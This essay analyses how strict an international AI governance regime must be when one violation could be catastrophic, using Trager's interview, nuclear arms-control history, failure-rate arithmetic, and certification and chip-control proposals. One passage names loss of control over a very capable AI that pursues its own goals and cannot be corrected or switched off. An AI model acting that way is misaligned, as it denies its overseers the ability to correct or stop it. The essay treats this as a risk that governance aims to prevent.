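# Extending an international AI regime when a single failure could be catastrophic

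## What it means for an international AI regime to fail

An international regime is the set of rules, institutions and checks through which states jointly govern an issue such as civil aviation. It need not be contained in a single treaty. Governments and researchers still disagree about what a regime for artificial intelligence should contain and how well it would have to work. All regimes sometimes fail because a state breaks its commitments, never makes them, or cannot control its own companies. Most agreements survive these failures, but some uses of advanced AI may be so dangerous that a single violation causes a catastrophe before anyone detects it. In that case, it is unclear whether an imperfect regime is worth having, and what would persuade states to accept a broader and stricter one later.

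Robert Trager, a social scientist who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, used two nuclear examples to explain the problem in *Robert Trager on International AI Governance and Cybersecurity at AI Companies*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview with Gus Docker dated 20 August 2023. The first was the agreement then in force between the United States and Russia, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. If one side cheated and built ten more, Trager said, the balance of power would hardly change, because each side supposedly has a secure second strike, meaning that it could absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker.

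His other example was a world that has banned nuclear weapons and has none left. A state that secretly builds a few would probably change the balance of power a great deal. People who have studied how to eliminate nuclear weapons therefore concentrate on "breakout" and on what others could do before the cheating state has a working weapon. Breakout time is the interval between the start of a violation and the point at which others can no longer stop its effect. The cheating is about equally small in both examples, but the other states can tolerate it only under the cap. Trager concluded that the two situations call for very different institutions.

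New START, the treaty that set the cap, expired on 5 February 2026. According to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026), this ended the limits, the inspections of missile, bomber and submarine bases, and the system through which the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about weapons movements. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Russia had already ended on-site inspections and data exchanges in 2023, though both governments said they were still observing the limits. According to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty by suspending verification, but never of exceeding the limits.

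No new treaty has followed. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. That period would have ended in August. On 19 November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

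So for about three years two rivals, by their own accounts, both kept to a cap without on-site inspections. American intelligence helped. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the US negotiating team, said the United States could tell on its own whether Russia was breaking its promises. But if Trager is right, the two countries could accept this arrangement mainly because modest cheating would not have mattered much. It is hard to imagine states accepting three years without inspectors in a world with zero nuclear weapons.

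### Failure, verification and extension

A regime fails when an event it exists to prevent happens anyway. A breach is not always a failure. The United States said Russia broke New START's inspection rules, for example, but never alleged the build-up that the treaty existed to prevent. Expiry differs from both, because it leaves no rule to violate. The failure rate is how often failures occur, per year or per attempt.

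Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement. The nuclear field has a well-developed form of verification, called safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Verification does not prevent a violation by itself; someone has to act on the inspectors' findings within the breakout time.

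"Expanding" a regime can mean several things. Extending its scope brings more activities under the rules, such as running AI models as well as training them. Extending its membership brings in states that had stayed out. Extending its depth imposes stricter duties and more intrusive checks on existing members. These aims can conflict, because a government that would sign a shallow agreement may refuse a deep one.

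### Four routes to failure

A member of a regime can cheat. States that joined the Biological Weapons Convention promised not to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but they agreed on no means of verification. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Trager recalled that the Soviet Union then had tens of thousands of people working on such weapons. He thought the convention had probably still made them harder for others to acquire, so even a regime that a member violated on a huge scale may have done some good.

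A state outside the regime can undermine it without breaking any promise. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that no country has a monopoly on AI development, so strict rules in the United States alone would not stop developers elsewhere. The same objection applies to proposals for a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Countries may refuse to halt their work if they expect a less careful outsider to overtake them. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed such a treaty, replies that not every country needs to join. It argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could detect and deter a project outside it. That argument holds only as long as a dangerous project needs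 those resources.

A company or a criminal can evade a government that is itself keeping its word. Theft is the obvious worry, because a trained model takes up little storage space and a thief can copy it. *Governance*, a chapter of the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), rates the likelihood of theft or leaks as high, and mentions the hackers who broke into the chip designer NVIDIA in 2022 and claimed to have taken its designs. Docker put it to Trager that theft might make treaties pointless. Trager drew the opposite conclusion. If anyone can use a stolen model anywhere, then control has to start earlier, with licences for development, and licensing across borders needs an international regime. He also guessed that future systems would need more computing power to run well, which would limit what a thief could do at home. (When the thief works for a government,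 the case is one of cheating by a member or of action by an outsider.)

A catastrophe can also happen while everyone obeys the rules, if the rules don't cover the dangerous models. Many AI proposals rely on a compute threshold, meaning that rules apply to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. This number is a proxy for danger that becomes less reliable as better algorithms produce the same ability with less computing, so a threshold that was sensible one year can let dangerous models through a few years later. Trager noted that a government that knew of such an algorithmic advance might have to show others the evidence before they would agree to a lower threshold, and that this could spread the advance. He also suspected that determined states could manage with older chips by using more of them for longer, which would defeat rules aimed only at frontier AI,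 the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

Rule-makers have misjudged what to control before. Trager recalled that officials once classified the uranium techniques they expected to work and left unclassified the ones they expected to fail. Their predictions were backwards, so some of the useful methods spread more widely than they would have otherwise. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) open a paper on AI and non-proliferation with a small drug company whose researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules and found a great many candidates within hours. A rule written for the largest AI developers would probably not have covered them. A regime would fail in the same way if a laboratory followed every rule and still had an accident.

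These routes to failure need different remedies. Adding inspectors increases the regime's depth, which helps against a member that cheats but not against a state that never joined. A badly drawn rule needs a change of scope, because a member can comply with it fully and inspectors would find no violation. Preventing evasion by private parties depends partly on each government's competence at home, which a treaty can require but not provide.

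### Which failures are tolerable

Trager said that whether the world can allow failures with AI depends on the use, and that in many cases it can, because prevention has downsides too. He thought it would be silly, for instance, to give up privacy rights to prevent the misuse of private information. Docker gave a recommendation algorithm, the software that picks what a website's user sees next, as a low-stakes example. A poor one may harm many people, but the harm builds up gradually, and a regulator who notices it late can still order a change or impose a fine.

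Two kinds of harm fit that pattern badly. One is help with weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, such as an engineered virus. The other is loss of control over a very capable system, in which the AI pursues its own goals and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. A fine after the event would be useless in either case. Trager wanted a very low failure rate for catastrophic risks and thought this would take a different sort of agreement. The MIRI team's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is an attempt at one. It would limit the scale of training, track AI chips, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

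The textbook chapter *Governance* illustrates the difference with a treaty that caps the compute used for training. If a model trained above the cap carries a significant risk of catastrophe, the treaty has to rule out such training entirely. If most models above the cap pose little immediate danger, the parties can watch for violations and punish them afterwards. The lenient version is easier to negotiate. Many treaties attract signatures because they carry small penalties or escape clauses, which occasionally excuse a state from its duties. A treaty that must prevent every deviation cannot include either.

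Where the line falls depends on evidence, which changes over time. Trager recalled that national security testers he spoke to in 2023 were unimpressed by the models of the day, which made things up and drew only on unclassified material. He accepted that assessment of those models but did not assume it would hold for later ones. Chatham House, the London policy institute, has also described the consequences of failure in AI governance as still poorly understood.

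### Trager's four questions

According to Trager, how strict a regime must be and whether states could build it depend on four unanswered questions. Docker took them from a chapter Trager sketched for a forthcoming textbook, and they also appear in *Governance*.

States need much less international governance of AI if newer systems can reliably block whatever older or rival systems attempt. They had no such defence against nuclear weapons. When a committee asked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer what would find an atomic bomb smuggled into New York in a crate, he answered "a screwdriver", because someone would have to open every crate. Software is sometimes easier to defend, and Trager noted that communities of programmers have made some openly published security code more robust. He guessed that defence against AI would work only if governments intruded much further on privacy, though he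 called this very speculative. The chapter makes a more pessimistic case, that an AI that makes it easy to create a pandemic is much more likely to exist than one that can protect everybody from pandemics.

The tolerable failure rate depends partly on defence, since a world that can block an attack can tolerate a few violations. Trager added that a state that can already destroy its enemy gains little from more warheads, so at some stage it has less reason to keep building them. AI may have no such stopping point, because each further investment could bring significant new abilities. If the steps that add power also add risk, governments will always have a reason to gamble, and Trager thought that an agreement with no room for failure would be very hard to reach in those conditions.

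Compliance may be hard to verify, because AI development is much easier to conceal than nuclear tests and states do not like letting outsiders into their security establishments. Trager wished for the equivalent of an airport sniffer dog, which signals that a bag is dangerous without revealing anything else about its owner, but in 2023 he did not think the technical means were close. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025), a report from the institute that Trager co-directs, describes approaches that it presents as workable, though it predicts severe political resistance to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

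If a small group of states can control the inputs to AI, it may set rules for everybody by refusing to supply those who break them, so fewer governments have to agree. Chips are the most likely input to control this way because their supply chain is narrow and, at the time of the interview, ran largely through Taiwan. Trager agreed that a few allied states could achieve a good deal by controlling chips, but he doubted that it would be enough. He pointed to China, which built an atomic bomb, a thermonuclear bomb and a satellite despite Western restrictions.

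### The remark of August 2023

In the interview, Docker asked how anyone could tell whether governments were sincere about regulating AI. Trager was then working on jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies that a state regulates AI to an agreed standard. The body does not inspect companies itself. Trager said this would not bring the failure rate to zero. If civilian developers had reason to do things where even one failure would be catastrophic, he said, the international regime would probably have to expand its role. He did not see much potential for that at the time, but said there might be more appetite for it in future.

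Trager was referring to expanding the regime's scope or depth, and he did not mention adding members. Political appetite is governments' willingness to accept the burdens and intrusions of an agreement, as shown by what they sign, fund and open to inspection. It can change quickly, perhaps after a warning shot, an event that makes an extreme risk credible to the public and to governments without itself being a global catastrophe. The first half of Trager's remark is a conditional argument whose validity does not depend on the year. The second half described the politics of August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, and cannot be taken as his view today. His institute, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has since taken up some of the missing groundwork. Its *International AI Governance* lists verification and the sharing of AI's benefits among its continuing projects.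 The MIRI team, which wants a far stricter regime than certification, judged in November 2025 that its own proposal would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but that the political will to do so did not yet exist.

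## How much failure an agreement can tolerate

Trager told the Future of Life Institute that the failure rate for catastrophic risks should be very low, but he put no number on it. A number helps, because a risk that looks small in any one year builds up over the life of an agreement. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophic breach is p each year, that it never changes, and that what happens in one year has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through one year safely is then 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is 1 − p multiplied by itself T times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the remainder:

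risk over T years = 1 − (1 − p)^T

If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, an agreement that runs for 30 years has about a 26% chance of suffering one. At 0.1% a year, the chance is about 3%. Keeping the 30-year total to 1% requires a yearly risk of about 0.034%, or roughly one in 3,000. The parties could not confirm from experience that an agreement was this safe until it had run for a very long time, because even an agreement with a 1% yearly risk has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe.

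### What makes up the yearly risk

The yearly risk is roughly the product of three quantities: the number of dangerous attempts per year, the chance that nobody stops an attempt in time, and the chance that an unstopped attempt turns out to be catastrophic. (Catastrophes that happen while everyone obeys the rules come on top.)

Suppose, using invented figures, that someone makes an attempt once every five years, the regime fails to stop one attempt in ten, and half of the attempts it fails to stop end in catastrophe. The yearly risk is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%. If the regime stopped 99% of attempts instead of 90%, the risk would fall to 0.1% a year. To reach 0.034% a year, it could fail to stop only about one attempt in 300.

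Better detection should also reduce the number of attempts, because a state that expects to be caught has less reason to try. If detection good enough to stop 99% of attempts also halved the number of attempts, the yearly risk would be 0.05% and the 30-year risk about 1.5%.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out a simple model of this effect. Their report is about a proposed processor, built into AI chips, that could prove what the chips had done or block forbidden uses. In the model, two rival powers have an agreement, and keeping it is worth 1 to each of them. Either can cheat in secret. Once the other side finds out, it abandons the agreement too and both race. The loser of the race gets nothing, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Cheating does not pay as long as

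value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe in a race) × chance that the first cheat wins < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state gains by cheating only if its chance of winning is above 74%. Quick detection keeps a cheating state's lead small, so its chance of winning stays closer to 50%. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56%, and detection that was fast enough before may no longer deter cheating.

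The IAEA faces a practical version of this problem because it has a limited number of inspectors and many states to watch. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2003) uses game theory to analyze how an inspector should divide its effort and how much effort it needs to deter every violation. But deterrence has less effect on a criminal who expects to stay anonymous, or on a government that thinks it is about to lose anyway.

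### When the risk changes or failures are linked

The yearly risk from AI is unlikely to stay constant, partly because better algorithms weaken a compute threshold over time, as Daley notes in *Proving the Negative* (2026). If the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and doubles every five years, the 30-year total is about 27%, slightly higher than the total from a constant yearly risk of 1%. Progress in defence would reduce the yearly risk over time. If it starts at 1% and halves every five years, the 30-year total is about 9%.

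Failures may also be linked. Two checks that each catch 90% of attempts will together stop 99%, but only if they fail for unrelated reasons. If there is a 5% chance that a single flaw disables both, about 6% of attempts get through instead of 1%, and the yearly risk in the illustration rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. Aarne and Petrie say it is difficult to rule out a software flaw that would let a state compromise large numbers of their proposed devices very quickly.

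One failure can also make the next more likely. The discovery of a secret data centre would make other governments wonder how many more there were, and some might start cheating too. The yearly risk before the first serious breach would therefore be a poor guide to the risk after it.

### Why stricter limits need stronger checks

Inspectors cannot prove that a country has hidden nothing, so arms controllers have usually required only the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A violation is militarily significant if it would change what one side could do to the other. Allan Krass, who studied verification for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in the 1980s, concluded that a workable standard had to rest on detecting such violations, because no system could be guaranteed to find every violation.

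The standard is easiest to meet when the permitted forces are large. Trager's ten extra warheads would add less than 1% to a force of 1,550 but 10% to a force of 100. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* concluded that a ceiling on retaliatory forces should be high enough that only a violation "too large to be hidden" could overwhelm them.

Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised the White House on science, expressed the same relationship as a curve, with the inspection an agreement needs rising as the arms each side keeps shrink. He still saw hope for deep disarmament. In his chapter of Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), he argued that countries that had largely disarmed would have fewer military secrets to protect, so inspectors could work more easily. He also thought that a small, well-protected missile force could insure each side against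 weapons the other had hidden, though countries that disarmed completely would not have this insurance.

Inspectors who test only a sample of devices are much less likely to catch a small violation than a large one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart and test about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a saboteur slips 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors have a 63% chance of picking at least one. If the saboteur slips in only ten, the chance is about 1%. According to Aarne and Petrie, breaking the rules on AI development would take a large number of compromised chips, but a thief might need only one to steal a powerful model. The same inspections could therefore be adequate for enforcing a limit on large training runs but nearly useless for enforcing a rule that no model may ever leak.

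When an agreement allows no weapons, the usual standard of timely warning of a significant violation is unclear. Pugwash (1998), an organisation of scientists that works on disarmament, said that nobody could tell in advance whether one hidden weapon or a hundred would be significant, or whether a day's or a year's warning would be timely.

The economist Thomas Schelling saw a more basic problem than inspection. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he complained that advocates of abolition hardly ever explained why such a world would be safer than one with some nuclear weapons. Governments would still have the experts and the laboratories, so the important question would be how many bombs each could build and how soon. Enough plutonium for one bomb would fit in his freezer. He believed that a responsible government would keep some plutonium in case of war and would have to assume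 that others had done the same.

In a serious crisis, all of them would then rush to rebuild. The first to finish could attack its rivals' facilities or demand their surrender. Knowing this, they would all keep plans ready for a quick start. Schelling called it "a nervous world". He suggested that a hurried agreement might offer a way out, with all sides building small deterrent forces under the inspectors already in place. O'Hanlon (2012) likewise wanted any abolition treaty to include clear rules on how the major powers could rearm after a violation.

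Schelling was describing an agreement that takes away the weapons but leaves the means of making them. An AI agreement could easily do the same. Aarne and Petrie note that if states only monitor each other's chips, each state keeps a large amount of computing power that it could turn to forbidden work on the day the agreement collapses. The race that followed might be faster and more dangerous than the one the agreement interrupted. Chips that block forbidden work would reduce this danger, but a state that found a way around the block would have a larger advantage, since its rivals' chips would still be locked.

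Governments have followed the logic of Wiesner's curve only loosely. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification provisions of 31 arms agreements from 0 to 100, using measures such as how much access inspectors get and whether inspections are automatic. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were important exceptions. New START scored 57, although its limits could absorb a fair amount of cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, although a small hidden programme could be extremely dangerous. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand inspections of each other. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, so the ranking is more informative than the exact scores.

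Stronger checks also bring security risks as well as expense. In early 1963, Daley recalls, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could establish whether a tremor was a bomb or an earthquake, but they were also an opportunity to spy. Both numbers were political judgements, rather than seismological ones, about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

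Another problem is false alarms, which limit how sensitive any monitoring system can be, as SIPRI's *The politics of verification* explains. Suppose monitors watch 1,000 lawful data centres and wrongly flag 1% of them each year. That makes ten false alarms a year, against one real attempt every five years in the earlier illustration, so only about one alarm in fifty is genuine. Investigating every alarm will cause many quarrels between governments, but if they get used to ignoring alarms, they will miss the real one. Under an agreement that can't tolerate any failure, they may have to act before they know whether an alarm is genuine.

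### Comparing an agreement with no agreement

Wiesner thought absolute security was obviously unobtainable. He wrote that negotiators should look for systems "less dangerous than the accelerating arms race" and that each side should be prepared to take some risks. The Stimson Center (1997), a Washington research institute, applied similar reasoning to nuclear abolition. It thought that no inspections could confirm every state's compliance, but that good ones might reduce the doubt enough for states to accept the remaining risk in return for the benefits.

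By this test, an agreement can fail to stop many banned projects and still be worth having. The figures below are again invented. In the row without an agreement, an "attempt" is a project that the agreement would have banned. Other states may still stop such a project through pressure, sabotage or their own defences.

| | Attempts per year | Not stopped in time | Unstopped attempts that are catastrophic | Yearly risk | Risk over 30 years |
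|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.3 | 20% | 50% | 3% | 60% |
| Leaky agreement | 0.2 | 10% | 50% | 1% | 26% |
| Agreement with false confidence | 0.2 | 40% | 50% | 4% | 71% |

The leaky agreement cuts the chance of catastrophe from 60% to 26%. That is still far above the 1% target for 30 years, and few people would call it acceptable. But a government that rejected the agreement for being imperfect would be accepting the 60% risk, unless it could actually get a better agreement.

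In the bottom row, the agreement deters just as many attempts. But governments trust the inspectors and let their own intelligence work and defences decline, so 40% of attempts get through. The world ends up worse off than with no agreement, even though there are fewer violations. With these figures, the agreement does harm whenever more than 30% of attempts get through.

SIPRI's chapter describes an extreme case of false confidence, in which Stalin was so sure that Hitler would keep their non-aggression pact that he ignored obvious signs of the coming German invasion. The chapter also uses a statistical model to explain why such a mistake is hard to notice from inside. In the model, one side moves missile launchers around a larger number of shelters and opens a random few shelters so that satellites can count the launchers inside. The same count can support both the belief that the other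 side is complying and the belief that it is cheating, so an observer who starts out trusting will tend to keep trusting. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to keep looking for violations alongside the international inspectors, which would be some protection against this.

The answer also depends on the top row of the table, which nobody can measure. Aarne and Petrie assume at least a 10% chance that an uncontrolled race would end in catastrophe. They base this partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. These answers are guesses, and they are not limited to the next 30 years. But a 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, and an agreement that left a risk of 1% a year would then be worse than none. Two governments could agree on how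 well the inspectors perform and still disagree about whether to sign, because one fears the race more than the other.

### An agreement that only has to last for a while

An agreement may not need to last thirty years. It could be useful if it held only until people had learned to control the dangerous systems or to defend against them. A yearly failure rate that is intolerable for a permanent ban may be worth accepting for that shorter period. If learning to control or defend against the systems took ten years, the leaky agreement in the table would carry a risk of about 10%, compared with 26% without it.

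This argument assumes that the agreement does not delay the solution. Suppose that safety research needs the same advanced models that the agreement restricts, so that the dangerous period lasts ten years without an agreement and 30 years with one. At a yearly risk of 3% without the agreement and 1% with it, the total risk is about 26% in both cases. The agreement would cut the yearly risk by two-thirds but leave the total risk about the same. Any case for a temporary agreement must therefore explain how people will use the time and which research the rules will allow.

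It also needs a way to end that does not set off the rush Schelling feared. Aarne and Petrie describe one possibility, in which a major incident persuades governments that the danger is real but leaves them unsure how large it is. The governments would first ban all computing jobs above a moderate size except those they knew to be safe, then add exceptions one type at a time. Loosening rules is easier to agree on than tightening them, because each change gives chip users more freedom and nobody has to fear that a later update will take it away. But if the rules can only loosen, governments cannot lower the original limit once better algorithms make smaller jobs dangerous.

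## The case for a limited agreement now, to be extended later

If a leaky agreement can be better than none, governments could begin with the agreement they are willing to sign today and tighten it later. Supporters say this would prevent some disasters straight away, unlike a perfect treaty that nobody signs. They also expect a modest agreement to create the regulators, auditors and records that a stricter one would need, and these take years to build.

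Trager prefers starting small partly because of the record of arms control. Diplomats have spent more than a decade in Geneva discussing limits on lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human decision. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said these talks had created some norms but not the binding law that campaigners wanted. He thought civilian AI would be easier to regulate internationally, because private companies were already doing much of the development and governments had working models for regulating civilian industries together.

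### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and ten co-authors, two of them from Microsoft, turned this preference into a detailed plan for jurisdictional certification in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whether states regulate AI properly.

Governments would first agree on minimum standards covering only dangers that concern everybody, so Europe, China and the United States could keep their different privacy laws. Trager's example was that no country should allow the release of a system that makes it easy to do harm that others cannot defend against.

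Each state would then put the standards into its own law and enforce them through its own regulator. Trager and colleagues describe three kinds of licence as an illustration. A developer would need one for each model trained with more than about 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would have to tell the regulator beforehand about the training plan, data and hardware. The developer itself would need a second licence, which would depend on its security and past conduct. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

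The international organization would audit governments, checking that each has the required laws and can enforce them. It would inspect companies only if a government asked it to, as a small country might if it could not afford its own technical agency. Even then, that government would impose any penalties.

Trade restrictions would give states a reason to get certified. Certified states would refuse to import products if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified state. They could also refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states. In Docker's hypothetical example, Denmark stays out, and Danish AI companies press their government to join because they can't sell abroad.

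In the strictest version, a state would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Enforcement is normally weak because every government would rather leave it to others to punish a violator. Under this version, the punishment would take effect by default unless governments acted together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch. It could also collapse if a state with a very large market left, because the remaining members would have much less reason to keep their own restrictions.

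They thought governments could agree on the structure within six months of a global summit while work on the standards continued. That is optimistic but not absurd. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, in about a month.

### What the plan borrows from aviation, shipping and finance

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well states oversee aviation and publishes the results. It cannot ground an airline, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short of the international standards. China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if they were issued under rules that meet the same minimum standards. A government that wants its airlines to fly to the biggest markets therefore has a strong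 reason to comply.

Shipping works in a similar way. The International Maritime Organization audits its member states but cannot punish them. Other countries, however, can turn away or detain ships from a state that falls short on important standards, and ships that have called at that state's ports may face expensive inspections and delays elsewhere.

The Financial Action Task Force sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It examines whether a country has the right laws and uses eleven defined outcomes to assess whether they work. It places countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Trager said listing appears to raise costs for a country's financial institutions, which then press their government to get the country removed. Certification would depend on AI companies putting similar pressure on their governments.

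Some evidence suggests that listing changes what governments do. According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with the task force's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The low starting point suggests that the rules required many governments to do something they were not already doing. But the figures do not compare listed countries with unlisted ones, so they cannot separate the effect of the lists from that of technical help or ordinary diplomacy. They also reveal little about how much money criminals still launder, which Trager and colleagues accept is hard to measure.

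The aviation figures have a similar weakness. The number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But aircraft also improved greatly in that time, and national regulators, airlines and airports do much of the work on safety. A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which Trager and colleagues cite, gives better support for the trade penalties. It found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that those with enforcement tied to trade and finance were the most likely to succeed.

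All three models come from fields in which the world can tolerate failures. There were still 23 accidents in 2019, and investigators could learn from each one before the next. The models are good evidence that outside pressure can get a government to improve its regulation, but much weaker evidence that such a regime could keep the failure rate close to zero.

### Where certification stops short

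The plan keeps international inspectors out of AI companies mainly to protect secrets. Trager thought the US security establishment would not let an international organization into OpenAI's offices to see how the company trained its models. He also doubted that anyone should want it to do so, since people widely believe that the IAEA has spies on its staff. National regulators would instead act as a firewall between the companies and the international body.

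Setting standards could still expose secrets, because a government that wants a lower compute threshold may have to reveal an algorithmic advance to justify it. Trager and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid this. Regulators could compare the compute used for a model with its test results to estimate its efficiency without seeing the algorithm. A state could also recommend a standard without giving its reasons, although other governments would then have less reason to trust the recommendation.

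The IAEA offers a precedent for handling secrets. After the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq, it began accepting information from national intelligence services. It limited access to a few staff members, made them sign confidentiality agreements, and let governments brief its director general in private. Trager and colleagues expect that similar procedures would help an AI organization but would not persuade the leading states to share everything.

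The plan does not cover military AI. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. Docker objected that if the American and Chinese armed forces had dangerous AI, the problem would already exist almost in full. Trager replied that civilian rules were what governments could achieve in the near term. He and his co-authors also hoped that methods tested in the civilian regime might later apply to armed forces. But a government that disliked the rules could use the exemption to avoid them by taking a project under military control, where the certificate would no longer cover it.

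Trager said a government could also stop applying a rule to its companies if it decided the rule was harming its security, though it might lose trade as a result. He saw this as an advantage because it makes the agreement easier to join. Like any escape clause, it suits ordinary harms better than catastrophic ones. States are most tempted to use it when the stakes are highest, and a state loses its certificate only after auditors have noticed the problem. A company could finish training a dangerous model long before then.

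Another weakness of the trade penalty is that it works best against a country that wants to sell AI abroad and depends on foreign buyers more than they depend on it. It would have little effect on a secret project with nothing to sell, and most countries would probably not refuse American AI products if the United States lost its certificate. Trager accepted that the failure rate would not be zero and claimed only that the plan "ameliorates some issues".

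### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes a more ambitious version of the gradual approach in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Four institutions would each begin with modest duties and take on stricter ones later.

The first is national regulation. Companies would start by notifying their government before a very large training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need permission to begin. Rules on security, data-centre audits and model releases would also tighten in stages.

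An International AI Agency would coordinate the national systems. Government institutes that test AI models would share their methods, and the regular AI summits would turn the best ones into common standards. Monitoring would begin with easy checks, such as whether companies had published the documents they had promised. It could then extend to remote checks of how chips were being used, and finally to visits by inspectors to the largest data centres to check the monitoring equipment for tampering. The agency would also share the benefits of AI, which would give countries without large AI companies a reason to join.

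A Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on states to comply. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards, and Belfield would apply the same principle to large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. The agreement could start with a registry of who owns these chips, which he thinks would need reports from as few as six companies. He argues that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon falls behind the next, so a country that lost access would feel the effect within a few years at most.

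The last institution is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to train frontier models together. If a pilot project succeeded, chipmakers could sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or exclusively for a time, and the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects. There might then be one place to watch instead of four or five. Belfield acknowledges that this would concentrate a great deal of power, and that the partnership would need strong oversight from legislatures and courts.

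Belfield's agency would go deeper than Trager's because it would monitor companies and data centres directly, though he describes the two designs as points on a spectrum. Its membership would probably be narrower. He expects it to consist of US allies, without China, because China objects to American chip controls, the US fears espionage, and the two countries are generally hostile to each other. China could still get advanced chips by accepting the standards, which he presents as better than a flat ban. But an agreement without China would leave out one of the states most likely to build a dangerous system, and its protection would depend on how long the chip controls could hold China back.

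The scheme also assumes, as Belfield states openly, that progress will continue to come largely from using more compute. Better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, would weaken all four institutions. He notes that governments intended to raise their compute thresholds, then around 10^26 operations, over time so that they would affect only a few systems, although better algorithms are a reason to lower them. Trager and colleagues' example threshold was a hundred times lower and would have covered models trained with a twentieth of the compute that Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

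### Whether limited agreements grow

Belfield expects the early institutions to create pressure for their own expansion. Governments that regulate strictly will not want other countries to undercut them, and companies will want a single set of rules. Both pressures are real, but they favour uniform rules more than strict ones. A company that wants uniform rules would be just as satisfied if every country adopted the weakest version.

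Belfield's own examples show that expansion can stall or go backwards. In the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against adding verification to the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, and AI companies would have the same worry. He also counted President Biden's executive order on AI among the foundations already in place in September 2024, but President Trump revoked it four months later.

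Even a regime that everybody obeys may not be making progress. In the 1990s a group of scholars argued that states generally keep their agreements without much enforcement. They saw violations mostly as management problems, and better management as the key to deeper cooperation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accepted the facts but rejected the conclusion. They argued that states write the rules they will have to obey and tend to avoid promises they expect to break, so high compliance is often a sign that a treaty requires little.

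Suppose that ten governments agree to license every training run above 10^28 operations, and that no company in any of the ten is planning one. Compliance is perfect without anyone changing their plans. The governments cannot learn from this record whether they would still comply with a limit that stopped a profitable or militarily useful project. Downs and colleagues warned against treating such a record as proof that governments can manage without penalties.

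Jurisdictional certification is open to this criticism because it starts from standards that everyone can accept, but including a penalty from the beginning partly answers it. A better test of such a regime would be whether it had led any government to pass a law, stop a project or give up a sale. By that test, the task force's rise from 36% to 76% is more encouraging than a steady 95% would have been.

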